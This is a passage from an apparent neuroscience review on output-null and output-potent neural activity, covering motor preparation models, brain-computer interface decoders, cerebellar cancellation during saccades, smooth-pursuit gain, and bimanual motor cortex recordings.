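The muscle receives the same input from all four states at the start. Changing q changes what happens next, while changing r makes no difference at the start or later.

There is a general test for this. Collect the variables into a vector x and write the dynamics as dx/dt = Ax, where the matrix A says how each variable affects the others. The output is Wx, its rate of change is WAx, the rate of change of that is W(A²)x, and so on. The output at any later time t is

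Wx + t·WAx + (t²/2)·W(A²)x + …

This stays at zero for all t only if W(Aᵏ)x = 0 for every k ≥ 0. Control engineers call the set of all such x the unobservable subspace. The earlier sections used the null space of W, which is the set of x that satisfy this condition for k = 0.

Here W = (1, 0, 0), because the muscle's output at any moment depends only on p. Applying successive powers of A gives Wx = p, WAx = ωq, W(A²)x = −ω²p, and then further multiples of q and p. These are all zero only if p and q are both zero, while r can take any value because it appears in none of them. The unobservable subspace is therefore just the r axis, although the null space of W also includes the q axis.

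These labels are again relative to the muscle, so another brain area might still read r. q has no immediate effect on the muscle, but it immediately affects p, so other activity within motor cortex reads q before the muscle responds.

Kao and colleagues draw a similar distinction between errors in the preparatory state. They call an error "prospectively potent" if it will alter the coming movement, even if it doesn't affect the muscles yet. Harmless errors come in two kinds. Some die out, as r does, because the network's own dynamics suppress them. Others cause large changes in neural activity during the movement, but these changes cancel in the readout. A pair of variables that drove each other as p and q do, but affected nothing else, would behave like the second kind and could stay active throughout the reach without moving the arm.

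In a realistic network few directions have exactly zero effect, so the modellers used a graded measure. They took the difference between the current state x and a state x* that produces the right movement, and calculated the total squared error in output that would follow if the movement began at once. For a linear network with readout W, this is

(x − x*)ᵀQ(x − x*), where Q = ∫ (We^(At))ᵀ(We^(At)) dt

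and the integral runs over all later times. The matrix Q (the observability Gramian) adds up every effect that a direction will ever have on the output. Directions for which the total is zero make up the unobservable subspace.

The network had 200 neurons and drove two joints of a simulated arm. At any instant, only two dimensions of activity could affect the joints. Over the whole movement, the number was about eight, because different directions take effect at different times and in different ways. Errors in most of the remaining dimensions had almost no effect.

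Preparation could therefore be inaccurate in most dimensions as long as it was accurate in a few. When feedback corrected mainly those few, the network was ready to reach after about 50 milliseconds, before most neurons had settled. This may explain an apparent conflict in the monkey data. Ames and colleagues found that the neural state typical of a long delay did not occur when there was no delay, which suggested that the brain could skip preparation. On Kao and colleagues' account, the states with and without a delay can match in the few dimensions that matter for the movement, even if they differ in the others.

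The modellers also simulated a disruption partway through preparation by driving 60 per cent of the inhibitory neurons for 400 milliseconds, which silenced much of the network. Afterwards, activity recovered quickly in the dimensions that distinguish one reach from another. The disturbance lingered, and at first grew, in a second set of dimensions, but these were 729 times less potent, and the reaches were still accurate. Experiments on mice that lick in one of two directions after a delay had found a similar selective recovery. This recovery is hard to explain if preparation only replays a fixed sequence of inputs, because such inputs would not respond to the disturbance.

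Selective recovery fits the theory but does not prove that the dimensions that fail to recover are inert. They might affect another downstream circuit or a later stage of the task. A more direct test would be to shift a waiting animal's neural activity along a direction the theory classes as inert and check whether the reach stays the same. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited* cites evidence that the variability of premotor firing declines during preparation. If the theory is right, variability should decline most in the potent directions.

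### What starts the movement

A prepared state can last for a second without any movement, so something else must trigger the movement. Churchland describes a two-step model in which inputs from other areas create the preparatory activity, and a triggering input then changes the network's dynamics so that the movement unfolds. He cites Inagaki and colleagues (2022) among the evidence. One of the reviews published with *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* cites the same work and two other studies to support a trigger signal separate from the inputs that specify the movement. The signal marks the change from planning to execution whether the animal times the movement itself or responds to an outside event.

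Kao and colleagues suggest how the brain could do this. In their model, signals pass from cortex to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and back, and this loop maintains the preparatory state. The basal ganglia, a group of structures that can inhibit the thalamus, switch the loop on for preparation and off for movement. Switching off the loop and the steady input that accompanies it has the same effect as removing the input −ωc in the first example. If they are right, exciting the relevant basal ganglia cells during preparation should slow preparation, and silencing them during a movement should disrupt the movement.

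A trigger that changes the dynamics makes it harder to test whether activity is never read. In the gated version of the example, s has no effect on p or q while the gate is closed, so a researcher who estimated A from the waiting period alone would conclude that s is unobservable, just like r. Once the gate opens, however, s determines the movement. Whether a direction is never read therefore depends on the readout and on all the dynamics that the network will go through later. Even if a direction can affect the muscles, a particular episode of activity along it may not. For example, if the animal abandons the reach and the gate stays closed, the muscles never respond to that value of s.

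### When it pays to prepare

None of this explains why the brain prepares at all. Other areas could in principle send all the necessary inputs during the movement, which would remove the risk of moving too soon. In *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024) investigated when preparing is the better strategy. They built a network of 200 neurons that drove a simulated arm, and let an algorithm choose inputs to the network at any time before or during a reach. The algorithm minimized distance from the target, movement before the signal, and the size of the inputs together.

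The best solution involved preparation. When the delay was at least 300 milliseconds, the total squared input before the signal was about 1.3 times that during the rest of the trial. Preparing made the reach faster and reduced the input it needed, because the network's own dynamics generated part of the activity that drove the reach.

Networks of two units show why this depends on the readout. In one network, the first unit drives the second and gets nothing back. If the arm reads the second unit, loading the first during the delay helps, since its activity will flow into the output. If the arm reads the first unit, only the second can vary while the arm stays still, and like r, it feeds nothing. In that case, the algorithm sent almost no input in advance. In another network, where the two units drive each other much as p and q do, the algorithm prepared regardless of which unit the arm read.

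Larger networks prepared more when activity starting in the null space eventually produced more output, and less when their activity moved more readily along the output dimensions. Together, these two factors accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in preparation among networks of the original type, and for 69 per cent among networks with other kinds of connections. Preparation is therefore worthwhile only if activity in the null dimensions later affects the output.

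These results show that preparation is the best strategy under certain penalties, but they don't show that those penalties apply in the brain. One reviewer of the first version objected that the inputs could control every neuron in detail, so the inputs alone could have done most of what the simulated motor cortex did. The reviewer suggested that other areas may be limited in how complicated their signals can be, rather than in how large. Schimel and colleagues then penalized inputs that changed quickly. Preparation still emerged, and given enough time it levelled off during the delay, as it often does in monkeys.

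The model still differs from Lara and colleagues' monkeys on reaches with no delay. It shows almost no activity in its preparatory dimensions, whereas the monkeys showed a brief but clear burst. Schimel and colleagues suggest that the brain's internal signal to move may lag behind the external one, which would leave a short time to prepare. Their algorithm also had the signal's timing in advance, unlike the monkeys waiting for a signal.

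The model did better with sequences. When it made two reaches in a row, its preparatory dimensions became active before each one, even with no enforced pause between them. Recordings from monkeys show the same pattern, so activity that is null for the muscles can set up the second reach while the first is still under way. Churchland takes this as a sign that preparation before a movement is a special case of something more general, and suggests that the brain may use null dimensions in a similar way when it corrects or cancels a movement. Null dimensions may also play a part in learning. *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories* (Sun, O'Shea and colleagues, 2022) describes systematic changes in preparatory activity that accompany learning a motor skill.

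## Brain-computer interfaces, where the readout is known

In a brain-computer interface, researchers choose the readout themselves, whereas in the arm experiments they had to infer it from the movements it was supposed to explain. Electrodes in motor cortex record spikes from several dozen neurons, a computer multiplies the spike counts by a matrix of weights, and the result moves a cursor on a screen. A monkey earns a reward for bringing the cursor to a target, and learns to do so by changing its neural activity. Brain activity affects the cursor only through this weighted sum, so the null space for the cursor can be calculated exactly from the matrix.

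### How the cursor reads the neurons

The interface that Hennig and colleagues used works in two steps. Every 45 milliseconds, a computer counts the spikes from 85 to 94 units (a unit here is whatever one electrode picks up, which may be more than one neuron). It reduces these counts to a list of ten numbers, z, which describes the patterns in which the units most strongly vary together. It then updates the cursor's velocity v:

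vₜ = Hvₜ₋₁ + Bzₜ + c

H carries over part of the previous velocity, c is a constant, and B has two rows, for horizontal and vertical movement, and ten columns. Neural activity affects the cursor only through Bzₜ. If a change in z gives zero when multiplied by B, it doesn't move the cursor, either immediately or later through the decoder. It can still affect the cursor later if it changes subsequent neural activity.

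Two of the ten dimensions are therefore potent and eight are null. With 90 units, the reduction to ten numbers discards another 80 dimensions, so 88 of the 90 are null for the cursor. Hennig and colleagues studied only the eight null dimensions within the ten-dimensional space, because earlier work had shown that a monkey's activity cannot readily leave that space. Neurons without an electrode have a weight of zero, so they don't move the cursor directly, although they may drive neurons that do.

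### An error signal that reaches the null dimensions first

Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017), in *Motor Cortical Visuomotor Feedback Activity Is Initially Isolated from Downstream Targets*, used a brain-computer interface to support a claim about arm control. Their macaques saw that something had disturbed a movement in progress. Motor cortex has to take in this information without sending an incomplete command to the muscles. The researchers found that its response began in output-null patterns and only later entered the output-potent dimensions.

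For the arm, the researchers could only estimate which dimensions were null, so they repeated the experiment with a brain-computer interface. Stavisky's doctoral thesis, *Advancing motor neural prosthesis robustness and neuroscience* (2016), reports that when he disturbed the cursor's motion, the neurons driving it began to respond after 70 milliseconds, but only in the decoder's null space, where activity doesn't affect the cursor. Activity in the potent dimensions began to change at 115 milliseconds and moved the cursor back on course.

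The interface result makes the arm result more credible, because it shows that motor cortex can produce this sequence when the null dimensions are known with certainty. It does not show that the estimated weights for the arm were right. The early isolation also may not need a special mechanism. If two of ten dimensions are potent, a response in a random direction has on average 80 per cent of its squared length in the null space, and the potent part of a weak response could be too small to detect. Stavisky and colleagues say it helped that the null space was large and that the circuit could change potent activity strongly when it made the correction.

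Stavisky compared the arrangement to a scratch pad holding "a rough draft that no one else will see", as quoted in The O&P EDGE's trade-press report *Brain mechanism that pauses before stimulus response revealed*. The output-null activity does not affect the decoder during those 45 milliseconds, but if it helps to produce the correction, other neurons must respond to it. The order of events does not prove that they do, because a separate, later input could have driven the potent response.

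An interface can also separate vision from bodily sensation. Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025), in *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, note that when experimenters distort what a monkey sees of its reach, signals from the limb still follow the real movement and conflict with the image on the screen. In their interface task, only the visual feedback depended on the movement. Whether the monkey moves its arm while using an interface also matters. Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-machine interface cursor position only weakly affects monkey and human motor cortical activity*, compared control with and without arm movement and found that the cursor's position had little effect on motor cortex when the arm was still.

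### Which null patterns the monkeys produced

Many patterns of neural activity move the cursor in exactly the same way. Hennig and colleagues investigated which of these patterns monkeys produce. They analysed 42 sessions with three monkeys, who each moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets.

Each session had two decoders. The first was intuitive, and the monkey used it for 200 to 400 trials. For the second, the researchers shuffled the ten numbers in z before applying B, so the same activity moved the cursor differently. The monkey then had 400 to 600 trials to adapt. The researchers used each hypothesis to predict the null activity under the second decoder. They could base these predictions on the activity recorded under the first decoder and the potent activity recorded under the second.

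The researchers compared predicted and observed histograms for each null dimension and each direction of cursor movement. If yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the observed and predicted shares of the data in bin i, the error is

½ Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

The error is 0 per cent for identical histograms and 100 per cent for histograms that don't overlap. With limited data, even a correct hypothesis would have an error above 0. When the researchers used one half of the second decoder's data to predict the other half, the error was 6.7 per cent.

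| Hypothesis | Predicted null activity | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal firing | Whatever needs the fewest spikes | 73.2% |
| Minimal deviation | As close as possible to a baseline pattern | 30.9% |
| Uncontrolled, uniform | Any value within the neurons' normal range, equally often | 56.6% |
| Uncontrolled, empirical | Any value seen under the first decoder, as often as before | 23.8% |
| Persistent strategy | Values seen under the first decoder when aiming the same way | 17.4% |
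| Fixed distribution | Values that accompanied the same potent activity before | 13.4% |

The first two hypotheses assume that the brain saves energy. Spikes use energy, and those that don't affect the cursor's movement seem wasteful. The uncontrolled hypotheses are based on the idea, familiar from research on muscles, that the nervous system corrects only the errors that affect the outcome. Null activity would then vary independently of potent activity. The persistent-strategy hypothesis also treats the two as independent, but assumes that the monkey starts from the activity it previously used for a given target and corrects only the potent part.

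The fixed-distribution hypothesis does not assume independence. Suppose two neurons produced four patterns equally often under the first decoder: (10, 20), (15, 15), (10, 30) and (5, 35). The second decoder reads their sum, so their difference is null. To move the cursor as required, the monkey now needs a sum of 40. Only the last two patterns have that sum, and their differences are −20 and −30, so the fixed-distribution hypothesis predicts these two values equally often. Under the empirical version of the uncontrolled hypothesis, the difference is drawn from all four patterns whatever the sum, so it also predicts differences of −10 and 0.

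The fixed-distribution hypothesis had the lowest error in 41 of the 42 sessions. The most informative comparison is with the empirical uncontrolled hypothesis, which draws on the same recorded activity and differs only in assuming that null activity does not depend on potent activity. Including that dependence cut the error from 23.8 to 13.4 per cent, so null and potent activity were coupled.

### What a change of decoder shows

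Changing the decoder changes what a pattern of activity does without changing the activity. In the earlier two-neuron example, a change in firing that was null for the reader with weights (1, 1) altered the response of the reader with weights (1, −1). With an interface, the experimenter can replace the first reader with the second in software. The change in firing then goes from null to potent without any synapse strengthening or any neuron firing differently, so nobody could tell whether it was null or potent by examining the brain alone.

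The brain might react after the decoder changes, and Hennig and colleagues tested whether it did. With two potent dimensions per decoder, at least six of the ten dimensions are null under both, and activity there should change little. They therefore examined the dimensions that were potent under the first decoder but null under the second. If the brain avoids unnecessary firing, variance in these dimensions should fall sharply. If it leaves null activity uncontrolled, variance should grow, because fluctuations there no longer move the cursor.

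Variance fell only slightly, by more than the fixed-distribution hypothesis predicted but by much less than the energy-saving hypotheses did. Average activity did not shift towards the energy-saving predictions. In dimensions that went from null to potent, variance changed little or not at all.

The monkeys still learned to use the new decoder. Golub and colleagues (2018) had found, in data from the same experiments, that monkeys kept a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and associated them with different cursor movements. The fixed-distribution result is stronger, because monkeys could have kept the same repertoire but used each pattern with a very different frequency.

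### Why null and potent activity are coupled

Null and potent dimensions are at right angles, but that doesn't make activity in them statistically independent. Suppose the rates of two neurons vary equally around their averages, with a correlation of 0.8. For a decoder that reads only the first neuron, the second is null. Yet whenever the first neuron fires 10 spikes per second above its average, the second fires on average 8 above its own. For a decoder that reads the sum, the null quantity is the difference, and it has no correlation with the sum. If the activity has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected null activity n for a given potent activity p is

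E(n | p) = n̄ + Cₙₚ Cₚₚ⁻¹ (p − p̄)

where n̄ and p̄ are averages, Cₚₚ is the covariance matrix of the potent dimensions, and Cₙₚ contains the covariances between null and potent dimensions. The coupling disappears only when Cₙₚ is zero, which requires the decoder's potent dimensions to line up with the principal axes of the population's variation. An arbitrary decoder will usually not do this.

In *Null Ain't Dull*, Kao and Hennequin suggest why the distribution stays fixed. Researchers usually think of motor cortex as controlling the muscles, but other brain areas also have to control motor cortex. Its internal connections make some combinations of firing easier to produce than others. If the controlling inputs have limited energy, activity stays within the range that these connections favour, whichever dimensions the decoder reads. Kao and Hennequin showed this in a model of one excitatory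 and one inhibitory population, where the best inputs produced much the same distribution of activity for different potent directions.

On this account, null activity may be part of the least effortful way to produce the required potent activity. The idea that the brain corrects only what matters could still be right, provided it applies to the inputs to motor cortex rather than to the activity within it. Hennig and colleagues accept this possibility, but they had no recordings from the areas that supply those inputs.

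### How much freedom remains

Coupling between output-potent and output-null activity limits what the brain can compute in null dimensions. If a task requires a particular pattern of potent activity, only some null patterns are likely to accompany it. Hennig and colleagues suggest that this could make it harder to plan the next movement without disturbing the current one.

Hennig and colleagues originally wrote that potent activity "determines" the distribution of null activity. After reviewers asked whether this meant that the brain does not use null activity for preparation, they withdrew the word as too strong and said that their results do not contradict the earlier arm experiments. Potent activity narrows the range of null activity without fixing a single pattern. In the four-pattern example, two patterns are still available when the sum has to be 40, and the brain could store a plan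 in the choice between them. Recordings from monkeys preparing a second reach during the first also suggest that the limit is not absolute.

The analysis is also not a direct test of preparation. It excluded data from when the cursor was within 50 millimetres of the centre, so it describes movements already well under way. It predicts how often null patterns occur for each direction of movement, not which one will occur at a given moment. A short-lived departure like the one Stavisky and colleagues found could therefore coexist with a stable overall distribution.

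The choice of decoders may also have favoured the result. Hennig and colleagues used only decoders that read the ten dimensions in which activity already varied, and they discarded 12 of the 54 sessions with such decoders because the monkey did not reach stable control. Excluding those sessions was reasonable, since an animal that has not learned a decoder may just repeat its old activity. But the decoders that a monkey can master within an hour or two may be those that work well with its existing activity patterns. The researchers note that weeks of practice with one decoder might weaken the coupling. They also speculate that similar coupling exists during arm movements, which involve more output dimensions.

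### Other readers, and the monkey's own model

The decoder's matrix describes exactly how neural activity moves the cursor, but it doesn't describe the recorded neurons' connections to the rest of the brain and, through the spinal cord, to the muscles. The reviewers asked whether some supposedly null dimensions were really driving the arm, which might explain the coupling. Hennig and colleagues replied that the arm did not move while the monkeys used the interface, so all the activity they studied was null for the arm, including the activity that moved the cursor. They added that unknown potent dimensions would have made their predictions worse. The first reply assumes that the arm stayed still because the activity was in its null space. A gate or a threshold between cortex and muscle could also have kept the arm still, and the coupling might then reflect how the same neurons work together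 during real reaches.

There is evidence that the brain also uses this activity outside the interface. A news report from Stanford, *Mental rehearsal prepares our minds for real-world action*, describes monkeys that learned a rotation task through an interface and could then perform it with their hands, although they had never done so before. Learning the task with a cursor must have changed something that the arm's control system could use.

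Another complication is that the monkey learns the decoder by trial and error, so it may treat a dimension as irrelevant when the decoder reads it, or try to control one that the decoder ignores. To allow for this, Hennig and colleagues estimated each animal's internal model of the decoder. They assumed that the monkey always aims straight at the target from where it believes the cursor to be, which can differ from the cursor's true position because vision is delayed. They then looked for the mapping under which the monkey's neural activity best fitted that aim. Errors in aim were large under the real second decoder but much smaller under the estimated internal model.

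The main results use the null dimensions of this internal model, but they also held with the null dimensions of the real decoder. The agreement matters because using the internal model reintroduces some of the inference that the interface was meant to remove. The experimenter's matrix determines which activity moves the cursor, but researchers still have to estimate from behaviour which activity the monkey is trying to control.

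## Two tests in the eye-movement system

A researcher can also measure a readout, instead of fitting or choosing it, by silencing neurons during a movement and seeing how the movement changes. The eyes suit this approach because, as Darlington and Lisberger point out, their motion directly reflects the action of the eye muscles and has only two dimensions. In *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, Fakharian and colleagues used this approach to test for cancellation in the cerebellum, which helps fine-tune movement, and found it. In Darlington and Lisberger's recordings from the frontal lobe, however, the preparatory activity does not seem to cancel, yet the eyes stay still.

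### Silencing Purkinje cells during a saccade

Saccades are fast jumps of the eyes from one target to another. Fakharian and colleagues recorded 520 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, while marmosets made saccades. These cells produce simple spikes most of the time. About once a second, an input called a climbing fibre triggers a complex spike, which briefly stops the simple spikes. Complex spikes come at irregular times, so the researchers could compare saccades that had the same start and target but differed in whether the simple spikes were interrupted.

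The interruptions slightly diverted the eyes. As an earlier study, *Complex spikes perturb movements, revealing the sensorimotor map of Purkinje cells*, had also found, the eyes veered towards the part of the visual field that most strongly activated the cell's climbing fibre. Fakharian and colleagues used this to assign each cell i a "potent vector":

wᵢ = (ρᵢ / Σⱼ ρⱼ)(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the direction the climbing fibre responds to most, and ρᵢ measures how sharply its response depends on direction. On average the eyes moved parallel to θᵢ, and they moved further when ρᵢ was larger. Since silencing the cell moves the eyes along wᵢ, its simple spikes must move them along −wᵢ.

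The researchers used climbing-fibre tuning to set each cell's vector, so the weights do not come from fitting simple spikes to behaviour. This is the main advance over the arm experiments. The weights are still not quite direct measurements of single cells, because the diverted saccades show only that the tuning predicts a cell's effect on average. One climbing-fibre input also reaches about eight Purkinje cells, and neighbouring cells tend to have complex spikes together. Fakharian and colleagues accept that an interruption probably silences many cells at once, so a potent vector describes the effect of a small group.

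A weighted sum also requires the effects of different cells to add. To test this, the researchers found saccades in which complex spikes interrupted two recorded cells at the same time, and grouped the pairs by the angle between their vectors. In one group the vectors were roughly parallel, and in another they were about 70 degrees apart. The direction and size of the eye displacement largely matched wᵢ + wⱼ, but for cells with similar vectors the displacement more than doubled. This may be because two simultaneous complex spikes are a sign that more of the neighbouring cells have also fallen silent.

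### Firing that cancels

Purkinje cells change their firing around saccades in every direction, including directions perpendicular to their potent vectors, and the changes last long after the eyes stop. Some cells fire faster and others slower. The made-up rates below show how such activity can have little effect. The four cells have equal weights and a resting rate of 50 spikes per second, and each pushes the eyes in a different direction.

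| Stage of a rightward saccade | Pushes right | Pushes left | Pushes up | Pushes down | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 90 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 40 right |
| Slowing down | 60 | 90 | 75 | 75 | 30 left |
| Just after the end | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | None |

The recorded population behaved in much the same way. Its weighted sum pushed the eyes forwards, then backwards once they began to slow down, which would help start and stop the saccade. The sum perpendicular to the saccade stayed near zero throughout, and the sum along it returned to zero at the end, although individual cells had not returned to their resting rates. Cells that increased their firing and cells that decreased it each showed this pattern as a group.

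The perpendicular result depends on the assumption that the full population of cells covers all directions evenly. The recorded cells did not, so the researchers replaced each one with eight copies rotated in steps of 45 degrees. They had also found that a cell fires at nearly the same rate for two saccades at equal angles on either side of its potent vector. Suppose a cell whose vector lies at angle α to the saccade fires at rate f(α). Its perpendicular push is −f(α) sin α, and that of its mirror-image copy is +f(−α) sin α. The two cancel whenever f(α) = f(−α), so with the copies included, perpendicular cancellation follows from the symmetry. The cells do have this symmetry, but the perpendicular pushes in a marmoset's own population will cancel only if its vectors are also spread evenly.

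Cancellation after the saccade is stronger evidence because the copies do not guarantee it. The push along the saccade is −f(α) cos α, so two cells with opposite vectors cancel only if they fire at the same rate. The researchers found that, after a saccade ended, a cell fired about equally whether the eyes had moved along its vector or in the opposite direction.

Cancellation also varied with the task. As saccade size and speed increased, the perpendicular pushes cancelled more precisely when the monkey was looking towards a target that could bring a reward, and less precisely when no reward was at stake. The connections are unlikely to have changed between one saccade and the next, so the difference probably came from the pattern of firing.

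### Strong firing with a weak effect

A neuron whose firing changes a lot during a movement does not necessarily contribute a lot to it. Fakharian and colleagues compared Purkinje cells with large and small values of ρ whose simple-spike rates changed by about the same amount during saccades. Silencing cells with small ρ moved the eyes less than silencing cells with large ρ, so each spike from the small-ρ cells had less influence on the eyes.

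The firing of the small-ρ cells also cancelled more. To separate this from the difference in weights, the researchers set ρ to 1 for every cell and recalculated the two groups' outputs. The large-ρ group's output was still about twice that of the small-ρ group. Small-ρ cells fire similarly for opposite saccades, so in the assumed population their pushes largely offset one another. For example, if a cell fires at 90 spikes per second for one saccade and 85 for the opposite one, it and a cell with the opposite vector produce a net push of only 5. With rates of 90 and 50, the net push is 40, although the highest rate is the same.

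*Math and biology meet in the cerebellum* (Churchland and Sawtell, 2025), a commentary published with the study, describes a puzzle that these results help to solve. Saccades need precise adjustment, but individual Purkinje cells fire imprecisely in both time and direction. Its subtitle distinguishes what neurons do from what they cause.

It is less clear why the brain produces spikes only to cancel them. One benefit may be speed, because individual Purkinje cells change their rates slowly, but subtracting one slow response from another can leave a brief burst followed by a pause. Speed does not explain the perpendicular pushes, which cancel completely. Fakharian and colleagues suggest that the spare activity could be a reserve for learning, in case an eye muscle weakens. They think it more likely that the cancellation was complete only because the marmosets could not move their heads. Gaze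 shifts normally involve the head and body too, so spikes that are null for the eye muscles may be potent for the neck.

### The gate for saccades

These results concern activity during and after a movement, so they do not show that cancellation holds the eyes still while the brain prepares a saccade. The brainstem has a well-established gate for that purpose, which *Blink Perturbation Effects on Saccades Evoked by Microstimulation of the Superior Colliculus* describes. Omnipause neurons fire steadily while the eyes are still and inhibit the burst neurons that generate saccades. When a saccade command arrives, the omnipause neurons stop firing and no longer inhibit the burst neurons.

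Jagadisan and Gandhi (2017), in *Removal of inhibition uncovers latent movement potential during preparation*, tested what happens when the gate opens early. To silence the omnipause neurons, they triggered reflex blinks in monkeys after the signal to move but before the usual reaction time. They also recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that sends commands to the burst neurons. With a blink, saccades began an average of 227 milliseconds after the signal, compared with 278 without one, and were just as accurate.

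On ordinary trials, collicular firing was correlated with eye velocity only after the saccade had started. On blink trials, the correlation began about 30 milliseconds before the saccade, and the eyes lagged the neural activity by 12 milliseconds, as in a normal saccade. The effect was subtle and appeared only when the researchers subtracted the small eye movement that a blink causes and looked at motion towards the target. It suggests that preparatory activity in the colliculus can move the eyes, and that the gate normally stops it. A fixed firing threshold does not explain why movement is normally delayed, because the blink-triggered saccades started from lower levels of collicular activity than ordinary ones.

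The gate also makes the cerebellar result harder to interpret. Fakharian and colleagues measured the potent vectors during saccades, when the gate is open, and applied them to the period after the saccade, when it is closed. The pushes may well cancel during that period, but the gate could have kept the eyes still even if they did not.

### Preparing to follow a moving target

Smooth pursuit is the slower movement with which the eyes follow a moving object. Darlington and Lisberger argue that it does not depend on the same all-or-none gate, because omnipause neurons slow their firing during pursuit rather than stopping, by an amount that depends on the speed and direction of the eyes.

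The recordings came from 146 neurons in two macaques, in the part of the frontal eye fields that helps to control pursuit. On each trial the monkey looked at a stationary spot for 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, then followed a target that began to move. In some blocks of trials the target always moved in the same direction, so the monkey could prepare. In others it moved in one of eight directions at random.

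When the direction was predictable, many neurons gradually fired faster before the target moved. Neurons whose firing increased more during preparation also tended to increase more at the start of pursuit, with a correlation of 0.55 in one monkey and 0.17 in the other. The 0.17 is within the range that Churchland and colleagues found for reaching using a different calculation, so single-neuron correlations do not clearly distinguish the two systems.

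The population analysis gives stronger evidence. Darlington and Lisberger used the start of pursuit in the eight-direction blocks to fit two weights for each neuron, one for horizontal and one for vertical eye velocity. This readout also worked in the predictable blocks, where it accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in horizontal velocity. They then applied it to the preparatory activity. Although the eyes were still, the readout predicted an average speed of 2.9 degrees per second, in a direction within two degrees of the upcoming eye movement. If the preparatory activity were output-null, the predicted velocity should have been close to zero.

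Darlington and Lisberger had recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions and combined them into an artificial population, in which one neuron could appear several times. The result held when each neuron appeared only once. It also held in an analysis they added at a reviewer's request, which was closer to that of the 2014 arm study. In this analysis, potent activity grew steadily while the monkey waited, whereas null activity rose early and then returned to zero. In the arm experiment, by contrast, preparatory tuning had been strongest in the null dimensions.

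Preparation and pursuit used partly different patterns of activity. Their main dimensions were about 65 degrees apart, so a change along the preparatory dimension has about 42 per cent of its length along the pursuit dimension. One reviewer thought the data fit the null-space framework very well, provided one did not insist on strict right angles. Darlington and Lisberger replied that their best evidence was the movement the readout predicted, not the angle. Their reply is reasonable, because different subspaces can still share enough activity to move the eyes, and the readout indicates that these do.

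### Setting the gain instead of commanding the movement

In its simplest form, Darlington and Lisberger's gain account is

eye speed = g × m

where g is the gain that the frontal eye fields set and m is the speed of the motion on the screen, which is zero while the monkey waits. The circuit model in *Neural structure of a sensory decoder for motor control* has a similar arrangement, in which a visual motion area drives pursuit through a direct route to the cerebellum, while an indirect route through the frontal eye fields adjusts the gain.

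Darlington and Lisberger measured the gain during preparation by moving the target at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds while the monkey was still waiting. The eyes responded more strongly the longer the monkey had waited. The peak response averaged 3.0 degrees per second when the monkey expected a fast target and 2.3 when it expected a slow one, giving gains of about 0.6 and 0.45. Responses were largest when the brief motion was in the expected direction, but they also grew with time for other directions. Preparatory firing varied similarly with time, expected speed and direction.

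On this account, preparatory activity has no effect on the eye muscles while nothing is moving, so it is output-null for them in the sense used here, although no cancellation is involved. The same activity becomes potent as soon as the target moves, without any change in the neurons that carry it. A readout of the form Wn cannot describe this, because the activity's effect depends on a second input.

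The evidence for gain control is indirect because the researchers measured gain and neural activity in separate sessions. They used the same monkeys and matched the timing, but could not check whether stronger preparatory firing went with a larger eye movement on the same trial. Other findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the idea. Electrical stimulation of this area moves the eyes smoothly, though Darlington and Lisberger attribute this movement to the artificial activity that stimulation creates. Humans and monkeys can also sometimes begin pursuit before anything moves, when g × m should be zero. *Anticipatory smooth pursuit eye movements scale with the probability of visual motion* notes that an earlier study of preparatory firing in this area could not compare that firing with the speed of these anticipatory movements.

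The readout was also fitted by regression, and weights fitted during pursuit, when visual motion is present, may be a poor guide to what the same neurons do when it is absent. That would fit the gain account, but the predicted movement would then not show what holds the eyes still. Signals from an unrecorded area could also cancel the preparatory activity further downstream.

### From the eyes to the arm

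Lebedev objected that the weights fitted in the arm study might reflect correlations rather than causes. Fakharian and colleagues largely answer that objection for one region of the cerebellum, since they derived the weights independently and found that the effects of different cells add. Their method does not transfer directly to motor cortex, which has no climbing fibres to silence its neurons at irregular moments. Even if the weights for the arm were known to be causal, someone would still have to show that activity cancels during preparation.

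Darlington and Lisberger show that a fitted readout can predict movement from preparatory activity while the eyes are still, so the null-space explanation cannot be assumed to hold for every motor area. They do not extend this conclusion to the arm. Some neurons in motor cortex connect to motor neurons directly or through one intermediate cell, which may make it hard to keep their activity from reaching the muscles unless it cancels out. In pursuit, by contrast, the output of the frontal eye fields combines with visual signals further downstream, which gives it an obvious place to act as a gain.

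They allow that the arm might use both mechanisms. The preparatory activity that Prut and Fetz found in the spinal cord, for example, could reflect motor cortex adjusting the strength of reflexes. In a test like the brief target motion, an experimenter could tug a waiting monkey's arm at different times during the delay while recording motor cortex and the muscles. If preparation strengthens a reflex, the muscles' response to the tug should grow with preparatory activity, even though that activity has no visible effect when nothing disturbs the arm. Cancellation alone does not predict that growth.

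## Activity that one reader ignores and another uses

Most of the experiments so far tested whether activity affects the muscles that are about to move. Activity with no effect on those muscles may still affect the other arm, another brain area, or sensors inside the muscles themselves.

### Two arms and one population of neurons

The motor cortex on each side of the brain mainly controls muscles on the opposite side of the body. But many of its neurons also fire when the arm on their own side moves and the opposite arm stays still. Ames and Churchland studied this in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* (2019), using two monkeys that turned a pedal with one hand while holding a second pedal still with the other. They recorded 1,150 units across both hemispheres and, in separate sessions, the muscles of both arms.

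Each muscle and neuron received a score from −1 to 1 for how much more its activity varied when one arm cycled than when the other did. A positive score meant more variation with the muscle's own arm or, for a neuron, with the arm on the opposite side of the body. The median for muscles was 0.86 in one monkey and 0.98 in the other, so most were active almost only when their own arm moved. The medians for neurons were 0.07 and 0.31. Small movements of the resting arm do not explain the difference, because neurons fired much the same whether that arm moved slightly or hardly at all.

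The two arms' signals separated at the population level. Ames and Churchland found the five dimensions that captured most of the activity while one arm cycled, then tested them on held-out cycling data. These dimensions captured 65 and 69 per cent of the variance when the same arm cycled, but only 7 and 2 per cent when the other arm did. Most neurons were active for both arms, so distinct groups of cells cannot account for the separation.

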